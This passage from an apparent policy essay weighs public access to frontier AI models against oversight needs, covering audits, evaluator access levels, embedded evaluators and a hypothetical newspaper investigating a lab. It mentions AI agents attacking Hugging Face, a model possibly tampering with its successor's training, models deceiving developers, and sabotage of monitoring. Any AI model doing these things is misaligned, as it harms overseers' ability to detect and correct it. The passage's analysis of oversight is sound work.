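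AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, accepts most of Patel's case but doubts that a public release without trouble would be strong evidence that the model can safely be used to build its successor. This doubt seems right, because ordinary customers never give a model the chance to tamper with its successor's training. Ninety days without trouble would therefore not show whether it would tamper if it could.

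### Faster rivals

Releasing a model shows competitors what is possible and lets them train their own models on its answers. Kokotajlo replies that rivals are already racing about as hard as they can, and that China's government will find out what American companies have built whether or not the American public does. He points to the Manhattan Project, which hid the atomic bomb from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

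The analogy is good on that point, but Soviet spies had to steal the information piece by piece, whereas publication would have given it to everyone at once. Kokotajlo's proposal avoids most of this problem because an API reveals what a model can do without revealing how to build it. Distillation is the main exception. He concedes that bad actors would learn some things sooner.

Others think that restricting models helps rivals. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, warning that the government's June limits on releases departed from the strategy for winning the race with China. It also mentions two evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American ones on cybersecurity. AISI's estimate that open-weight models were still four to seven months behind in mid-2026 suggests that those results overstate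 China's progress. But the June directive gave foreign users a good reason to switch to Chinese models, which they can turn to if they lose access to American ones.

The rivalry argument is therefore a weak reason to keep finished products from the public, but a rather stronger one to limit distillation and protect weights.

### Loss of privacy

The ability that lets a citizen connect a minister to a shell company also lets a stalker connect an anonymous account to a home address. Researchers have measured this danger better than most of the others.

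Singling people out in large datasets does not always require AI. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) examined 15 months of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people. Four points, each consisting of an hour and the location of a phone mast, were enough to single out 95% of them.

Language models can do something similar with ordinary writing. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues gave models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to infer details such as the writer's home, age and income. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of paying people to do the work. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen and colleagues matched pseudonymous accounts to particular people. At best, their system found 68% of the targets, with 90% of its identifications correct. The best older method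 found almost none at that level of accuracy.

If someone got the same results on 10,000 anonymous accounts, they would correctly identify the people behind 6,800 and name the wrong person for about 760. The false matches could do as much harm as those in Boston, and the correct ones might expose whistleblowers that oversight depends on.

Withholding the newest model would not restore this privacy, because the model used in the 2023 experiment is now far behind the best ones. An AI company trying to identify a leaker can also use its own unreleased models and its employees' emails, whether or not the public has access to strong models. Wider release mainly helps people who had neither, such as abusive former partners and small governments. Safeguards can block obvious requests to unmask someone, but an investigator trying to find out who owns a company may make a very similar request.

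### More data and computing power

Equal access to a model would not make the public as powerful as a developer or a state. Patel cites an estimate from a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness that Anthropic accounts for about a third of the world's use of Claude and devotes more than 70% of its computing power to training, experiments and its own use of the model. A citizen with a monthly subscription to the same model could not use it on that scale.

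States have far more data than citizens do, so an intelligence agency would probably gain more than citizens from a model released to everyone. Release could even widen the gap between what each can find out.

But agencies and developers will have strong models whether or not the public does, and the public would surely be worse off if no one else had them. An investigator also doesn't need to match an agency's total output, since a single well-documented fact can be enough to discredit an official account. This objection shows that public access won't produce equality, which is a reason to limit what states and companies may do with their data, but not a good reason to keep models from everyone else.

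### Open weights

Releasing a model's weights, rather than only offering access through an API, frees investigators from depending on the developer. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) points out that the developer of a closed model can only promise confidentiality, whereas an open model can guarantee it technically. Outsiders can also examine an open model for hidden faults before a hospital or ministry starts using it.

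The article acknowledges that users can remove an open model's refusals, sometimes very easily, and that the developer may be unable to recall the model. But it argues that governments should allow open release by default and restrict it only on good evidence of harm, partly because the best models at the time gave bad actors only "negligible advantages". That view was reasonable in August 2025, but Mythos Preview made it untenable for cybersecurity eight months later. The article's fallback, independent testing before release and a documented decision, is now easier to defend.

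Overseers may not need open weights at the frontier, because public models a few months behind can read most documents well enough. The best of these need expensive hardware, but a university or a group of newsrooms could share it. Konwinski wants something similar for science, a "research commons" with its own computing power and access to state-of-the-art models, though it would cost far more than a machine for reading documents.

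Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that law should treat each component of an AI system separately, and that openness is neither all-or-nothing nor inherently good or bad. This approach is useful for Tarn, because releasing its weights would let outsiders repeat the biological tests but would also give everyone a model that helps with weapons, while publishing a list of its trials would not carry that risk.

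### The chance of exposing a concealed fact

A simple calculation shows when a stronger model is the best remedy. Suppose a company is hiding something. Let *a* be the chance that outsiders obtain the evidence, *n* the chance that they then see what it means, and *v* the chance that they can then prove it. The chance of exposure is

*P* = *a* × *n* × *v*

The figures in the table are invented.

| | Access (*a*) | Analysis (*n*) | Verification (*v*) | Chance of exposure |
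|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.4% |
| Stronger analysis | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 7.2% |
| Wider access | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 14.4% |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 43.2% |

Tripling any one of the three numbers triples the result, but access matters more here because it starts so low. Perfect analysis would raise the chance of exposure to only 8%, while perfect access would raise it to 24%. With the Epstein files, Congress had already forced the release of most of the evidence. If access is 1 and the other numbers stay the same, tripling analysis raises the chance from 24% to 72%, so strong models are most valuable after disclosure.

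One argument for public access is that many people would examine the evidence. If 20 groups each had an independent 30% chance of understanding it, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.7^20, or more than 99.9%. But if they could get the evidence only through a leak or a court order, the overall chance of success still could not exceed 8%.

The formula fails when the stages affect one another. Stronger analysis can uncover new evidence. For instance, comparing years of published reports with a model might reveal that the number of trials does not add up, which would show a regulator which files to demand. If that doubled access to 0.2 while analysis tripled, the chance of exposure would be 14.4%, the same as from raising access to 0.6 alone. Conversely, a company that buries the evidence in a hundred thousand pages might raise access to 0.6 but cut analysis to 0.05, which would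 bring the chance back to 2.4%. If convincing forgeries halved the chance of verification, the best case in the table would fall from 43.2% to 21.6%.

A company that expects outsiders to have strong models may also react by behaving better, which leaves less to expose, or by keeping fewer records. The formula covers neither reaction. It also stops at exposure, so it leaves out the years robodebt's victims spent getting a response.

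*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a plan from the AI Futures Project that would increase both access and analysis. Roughly, a treaty between the United States and China would let everyone see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment a researcher can run. This goes far beyond releasing models and would first require the two governments to agree on a great deal, but it comes closer than an API to what the last row of the table requires.

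### Necessary, helpful or sufficient?

Oversight does not strictly require public access to strong models today, because it can succeed without that access. For example, METR and Redwood used transcripts the public had never seen to correct OpenAI's account of why its agents attacked Hugging Face.

Public access to strong models could become necessary for some kinds of oversight if official overseers could not or would not publish what they knew, the evidence was public anyway, and it was too large or too technical for people with older models to analyze. The first condition is realistic, since the White House has already told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. The other two hold only occasionally so far, because most of the important evidence about AI companies is not public.

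Access to strong models helps oversight if it makes people more likely to find something out, as it plainly does when they have large collections of documents to search. It is much less clear how much the public would gain from the newest model over one that is six months old. The anonymous *Model access for third parties* suggests that things would probably go better if the public had the same models as insiders, but treats access for safety researchers and auditors as a separate and more tractable question.

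Public access to strong models is not sufficient for democratic oversight. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes releasing an AI system from access to it, which also depends on people's resources and whether they can use the system for what they need. A model can also analyse only what its user can obtain. Between 9 and 12 June, anyone could pay to use Fable 5, one of the strongest models in the world, but no customer could have used it to read the government's evidence for withdrawing it.

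## Which forms of access short of public release could serve oversight?

Outsiders who want to study a model need different access from those who want to use it to analyse other evidence. An evaluator studying a model may need versions without safeguards, measurements of its internal workings and records of its training. A reporter sorting leaked files instead needs a capable model that will not refuse the job, and some assurance that the developer won't read the files.

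In 2026, developers mostly offered independent evaluators access to their models for study. OpenAI let METR test GPT-5.6 Sol without its filters, but permission to test a model does not include permission to use it on another company's records.

Even evaluators cannot always get access to a model without safeguards. In mid-2026 Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, could use Fable only with the model's strict filters on AI research. A METR researcher said that always working under those filters would badly hurt METR's ability to measure how well models do AI research. METR had not said publicly whether it had to work that way. The researcher expected METR to object publicly if a company denied it necessary access, but probably only after the model's release.

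### Third-party audits

In a third-party audit, an outside body examines a developer's claims, systems and practices using information that is not public. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | Typical length | Main evidence | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
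|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests through an API and the company's own statements | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of logs, internal documents and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and records, with continuous monitoring | Sabotage of the monitoring, or collusion | Several million dollars a year |
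| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

An AAL-1 audit would probably not catch Tarn, because the auditors would take its statement about 462 valid trials largely at face value. An AAL-2 audit might. If the auditors read a random 50 of the 500 trials, the chance that their sample would include at least one of the 38 that Tarn discarded is

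1 − C(462, 50) / C(500, 50) ≈ 98%

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. But if Tarn gave the auditors a list of only 462 trials, the chance would be zero. Auditors at this level assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At AAL-3 they could search the company's systems for the missing trials themselves.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, because an accurate audit of one product can still mislead. They call one form of this problem "portfolio blindness", in which auditors approve the best-known model and overlook a riskier one elsewhere in the company. The attack on Hugging Face, six months after they published, fits the description well, since it came mainly from a prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release.

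Auditing six developers once a year at AAL-2 would have a modest cost of about $6 million, which is 40% of CAISI's budget this year. Deciding who should pay is harder. Companies usually pay their own auditors, which gives an auditor that hopes to be hired again a reason to be lenient. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. A firm that audited six AI developers for equal fees and had no other income would get 17% from each. It would need at least seven such clients to get below 15% and 11 to get below 10%, and there may not be 11 frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues therefore want other ways of paying auditors, and at AAL-3 they would rule out payment by the audited company altogether.

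Audits of this kind are voluntary, but governments could discourage refusal by buying AI only from audited companies. If a company agrees to an audit but withholds records without a good reason, the auditors should assume the worst and say so in their report. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. The public would get a summary of its scope, assurance level and conclusions. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions.

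The public would have to trust the auditors, so the proposal includes a body to inspect them, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Contributors expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly during 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily. Many of them work for organisations that might carry out or insure against such audits, which is a reason for some caution about these optimistic dates.

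### How much evaluators can see

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts what an evaluator gets to see into three categories, AL1, AL2 and AL3. These labels are easy to confuse with assurance levels, which describe how far to trust a conclusion.

At AL1, evaluators have "black-box" access, so they can prompt the model and read its outputs but learn little else about it. AL2 adds "grey-box" access to some internal measurements, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, along with substantial documentation. At AL3, evaluators have "white-box" access to everything, including the weights, and can fine-tune the model to test whether it has a dangerous ability that its refusals hide.

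These categories are meant to specify what the EU's Code of Practice means when it asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code says this may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. They suggest AL1 for a minor update and AL3 for a model far more capable than its predecessors. This is their own interpretation, and the EU's AI Office doesn't have to accept it.

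Evaluators need time as much as they need access. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, but Apollo and Britain's AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Evaluators with little time cannot easily repeat a test that went wrong, so they may miss a dangerous ability or report one that isn't there.

The Code also says that evaluators should have adequate resources, such as computing power and engineering support. An evaluator could argue that these resources include the developer's best model, to help with the work. Evaluators would then have a limited right to use models as well as study them, but this is a generous reading because the clause does not mention such use.

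### The security risks of access

Developers usually restrict access for security reasons. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI report that Google supported, tries to specify the security risks. Based on three workshops and further consultations, with 39 experts in total, it presents a matrix of eight types of access and eight types of security risk. The report rates a combination "high" if the access is a main route to the harm, "medium" if it makes the harm considerably easier, and "low" if it contributes only indirectly.

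Permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest form of access. It is rated high-risk for tampering with the model, bypassing its safeguards, using it as a weapon, and keeping access after the work is over. Read-only access to the internals is rated high-risk only for theft of the model and accidental exposure. Questioning a model and seeing its test results are the safest forms overall. Questioning is rated high-risk only for jailbreaks, and seeing test results only for accidental exposure.

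This is useful for oversight because the safest types of access are often the ones an investigator needs. Tarn's trial records are test results, which an investigator can count without access to its weights. Hurel and colleagues say their ratings are only indicative, and the ratings cover risks to security rather than the risk that nobody catches a false claim. Still, a developer that withholds a list of trials because its weights might be stolen is citing a risk from a different row of the matrix.

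Some of the recommended precautions, such as passwords that expire automatically, would not bother anyone, but others would be a serious problem for journalists. Developers would log and review evaluators' sessions, and evaluators would have to report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours. These terms are acceptable to an evaluator working with the company but not to a reporter with a confidential source inside it.

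### Outside staff inside companies

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the best reason for this arrangement. Evaluators used to test the final version of a model shortly before its release. Testing at that stage could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Evaluators also need to see whether a company's monitoring covers every use of a model and what staff do when it raises an alarm.

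Anthropic began giving independent evaluators internal access in October, starting with six METR employees who have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic has about 5,000 employees, so there is roughly one METR evaluator for every 800. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators and mentions early talks with Hugging Face.

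The terms of publication have improved since the spring. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI showed METR their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but each could withdraw without the public ever knowing, at any point before it approved the use of its information. METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies.

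By November METR had the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something. It needed that right for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR published its main conclusions with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

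OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI won't confirm something.

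Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access, because OpenAI chooses which resources to provide based on what each assessment needs. METR's first assessment, for example, will cover only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, though METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to contracting than to oversight.

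Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff, is not independent enough, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges thinks an accountant in that position would probably have to step aside.

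Legal authority matters most. A bank that expels its supervisor breaks the law, whereas Anthropic would only break a promise by expelling its evaluators. A promise made in front of the whole industry still has some value, and METR's staff have already seen records that no regulator had demanded. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have also attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on the dangers of AI.

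More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter whose proposals would address part of the problem. They want evaluators to have full editorial control, do no other significant business with the developer and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also want each company to admit several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. In November, METR wrote its own conclusions but could not publish most of the best evidence for them, so it is debatable whether it had full editorial control.

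Giving evaluators access may also not achieve much if their findings have little influence on development decisions, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns.

### Legal protection for independent researchers

Researchers can test a public model without being invited, but trying to get dangerous answers out of it may break the company's terms of use. The company can then close their accounts or sue.

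Social media companies have both cut off researchers' access and sued over their research. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising, saying their browser tool collected data without permission. In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that had criticised the company, over how the group gathered data for its research. A federal judge dismissed the case the next year and wrote that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. The group still had to pay lawyers, and a freelance researcher facing the same suit might have withdrawn the findings.

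A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a company's terms, that people who research in good faith and follow certain rules will not be penalised for it. It works best if it covers both lawsuits and account closures. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people with hacking for good-faith security research, but that policy does not bind companies. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbours for researchers and auditors who follow established practice. Auditors need this protection because a small firm might decline to audit the most dangerous systems if one lawsuit could cost far more than its fee.

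A safe harbour for researchers is the cheapest of the arrangements because they pay their own costs. They can publish what they like, usually after giving the company time to fix any flaw. However, they see only what customers see, so a safe harbour would let them test Tarn's model again without giving them access to the company's records.

### Publicly funded computing power

A government can pay for computers on which outsiders run open-weight models, so they can work independently of developers without buying hardware. The US National Science Foundation has piloted a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource since January 2024, and California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Both are mainly for research, so a newspaper would probably need a university partner.

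The body that allocates public computing time can refuse applicants, and it ultimately depends on public money. Public computing power is therefore better suited to investigating companies than to investigating the government that funds it. Users would also have somewhat older models, though these are often good enough for reading documents.

Outsiders with enough money could also trade computing power for access. Developers are short of chips, so the owner of a large data centre might rent it only to a developer that gives the owner access to its best internal models. That deal would last longer than most favours because the developer would lose computing power by ending it. But a data centre that large could cost a billion dollars or more, which rules out every newsroom, and a government could still forbid the developer to share its models.

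### Vetted access for newsrooms and watchdogs

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program let approved security specialists use models with looser safeguards. A similar programme could give approved newsrooms, human rights groups and consumer watchdogs access to models that would otherwise refuse to help with their work. The developer would check the identity of these groups, and they would promise to keep dangerous material secure. They would probably pay the normal price, perhaps with help from a foundation. They would decide for themselves what to publish.

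Companies have a clear reason to help cyber defenders, whose work protects the companies' own customers, but much less reason to help someone investigating them. Outsiders now tend to get special access through individual negotiations, usually because an employee or a small team inside the company argues for them. This arrangement works for a safety group whose research the company can use, but a group collecting evidence of the company's recklessness has nothing to offer in return. If such a group stays on good terms with the company to keep its access, it may start to soften its findings.

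A company can also politely refuse a watchdog access by saying that the risk of misuse is too high, which outsiders will struggle to disprove, or that it cannot give access to one group without giving it to everyone. Worse, it could admit watchdogs that never criticise it or lack the skill to find problems, and then advertise its openness.

Watchdogs would find it hard to guess which objection will keep them from getting access, so dealing with the obvious ones in advance, for example by paying for better security, may not be enough. Project Glasswing chose organisations for the importance of their software, so excellent security would not have got a newspaper in. After the June directive, the obstacle was nationality.

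It would be more useful for each developer to publish its rules for granting outsiders access. A rejected applicant could then point to any rule the company had broken, and everyone could see when the rules changed. A specialist organisation could negotiate for many small groups at once, so that no newsroom had to risk antagonising the company alone. Developers could also agree to let auditors use their best models to examine other developers. OpenAI has no obvious reason to stop an auditor from using its model on Anthropic's records, though it might worry that its own secrets would be examined next.

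All of these forms of access remain voluntary. Investigators whom a company regards as enemies would need a law requiring access on equal terms, and lawmakers would have to accept that investigators' access is a check on power rather than a favour to the press.

### A newspaper investigates Tarn

Suppose a regional newspaper, the *Ledger*, has the leaked Tarn files, including the 500 conversations about biological weapons. Every public model it tries refuses to read them. Tarn has a version of its own model with looser safeguards that would read them well.

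The *Ledger* could apply to Tarn's own vetted access programme, but it would have to state the purpose of its work on the application form. If it answered honestly, Tarn would learn about the leak, and if it answered vaguely, Tarn would have grounds to cancel the account later. Tarn might also reject the application and admit a trade magazine that depends on Tarn's advertising. If the *Ledger* got in, it would have to send the files to Tarn's servers, where Tarn would see from routine session logs which documents had leaked. Tarn could compare them with its records of who had opened those documents, and the source might lose their job before the story appeared. Tarn could also close the account halfway through the work.

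Suppose instead that a law requires developers to place copies of their restricted models on a publicly funded centre's computers, which the developers cannot access. An independent panel decides who may use the models, and the *Ledger* brings its files on an encrypted drive. Tarn cannot use its own systems to see what the *Ledger* does. The centre's biosecurity officer lets the reporters take away the count of discarded trials and a description of the answers, but not the answers themselves.

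The danger is smaller but remains. Several people at the centre know about the leak, and if one of them talked, Tarn could ask a court to order the return of stolen trade secrets. The government appoints the panel, so it could show favouritism and might make a newspaper that had embarrassed a minister wait for months. Although Tarn could not cut off the *Ledger*, it could lobby for a smaller budget for the centre. A copy of a restricted model held outside the company would also give thieves another target, which is presumably the objection Tarn would raise in public.

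The *Ledger* doesn't really need Tarn's model. If a rival accepted the work, using its restricted model would keep the files away from Tarn, and the centre could run a good open-weight model without any new law. The case for forcing Tarn to supply its model is therefore weak unless Tarn is far ahead of everyone else or no other developer will help.

### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Obtaining evidence | Analysing it | Verifying the finding | Making the responsible body answer |
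|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party audit | Good from AAL-2 upwards, if auditors can sample complete records | Good | Good, but the public sees a summary | Weak unless regulators or customers act on it |
| Model evaluation at AL1 to AL3 | Good on the model, poor on the company | Good with enough time | Better at each level | Weak, since the developer can release the model anyway |
| Staff placed inside companies | Very good while the company cooperates | Good, but teams are small | Limited by redactions | Weak, since the company can end the arrangement |
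| Legal protection for researchers | Only what customers can see | No direct help | Good, because others can repeat the tests | Some help, because critics can publish safely |
| Public computing power | None | Good, with somewhat older models | Good, because others can rerun the analysis | None |
| Vetted access for newsrooms and watchdogs | None | Very good, if the developer cannot see the files | Some help | Some help, through publicity |

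The arrangements that produce evidence depend mostly on the developer's cooperation, and would work better combined with those that produce little evidence but leave investigators free to be hostile. The *Ledger* cannot prove that its files are genuine, but an auditor inside Tarn could compare them with the originals in an afternoon, using the leak to identify which 38 trials to request. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators of serious incidents to have complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models involved. An investigator with a legal right to these could follow up a newspaper's story without the company's consent.
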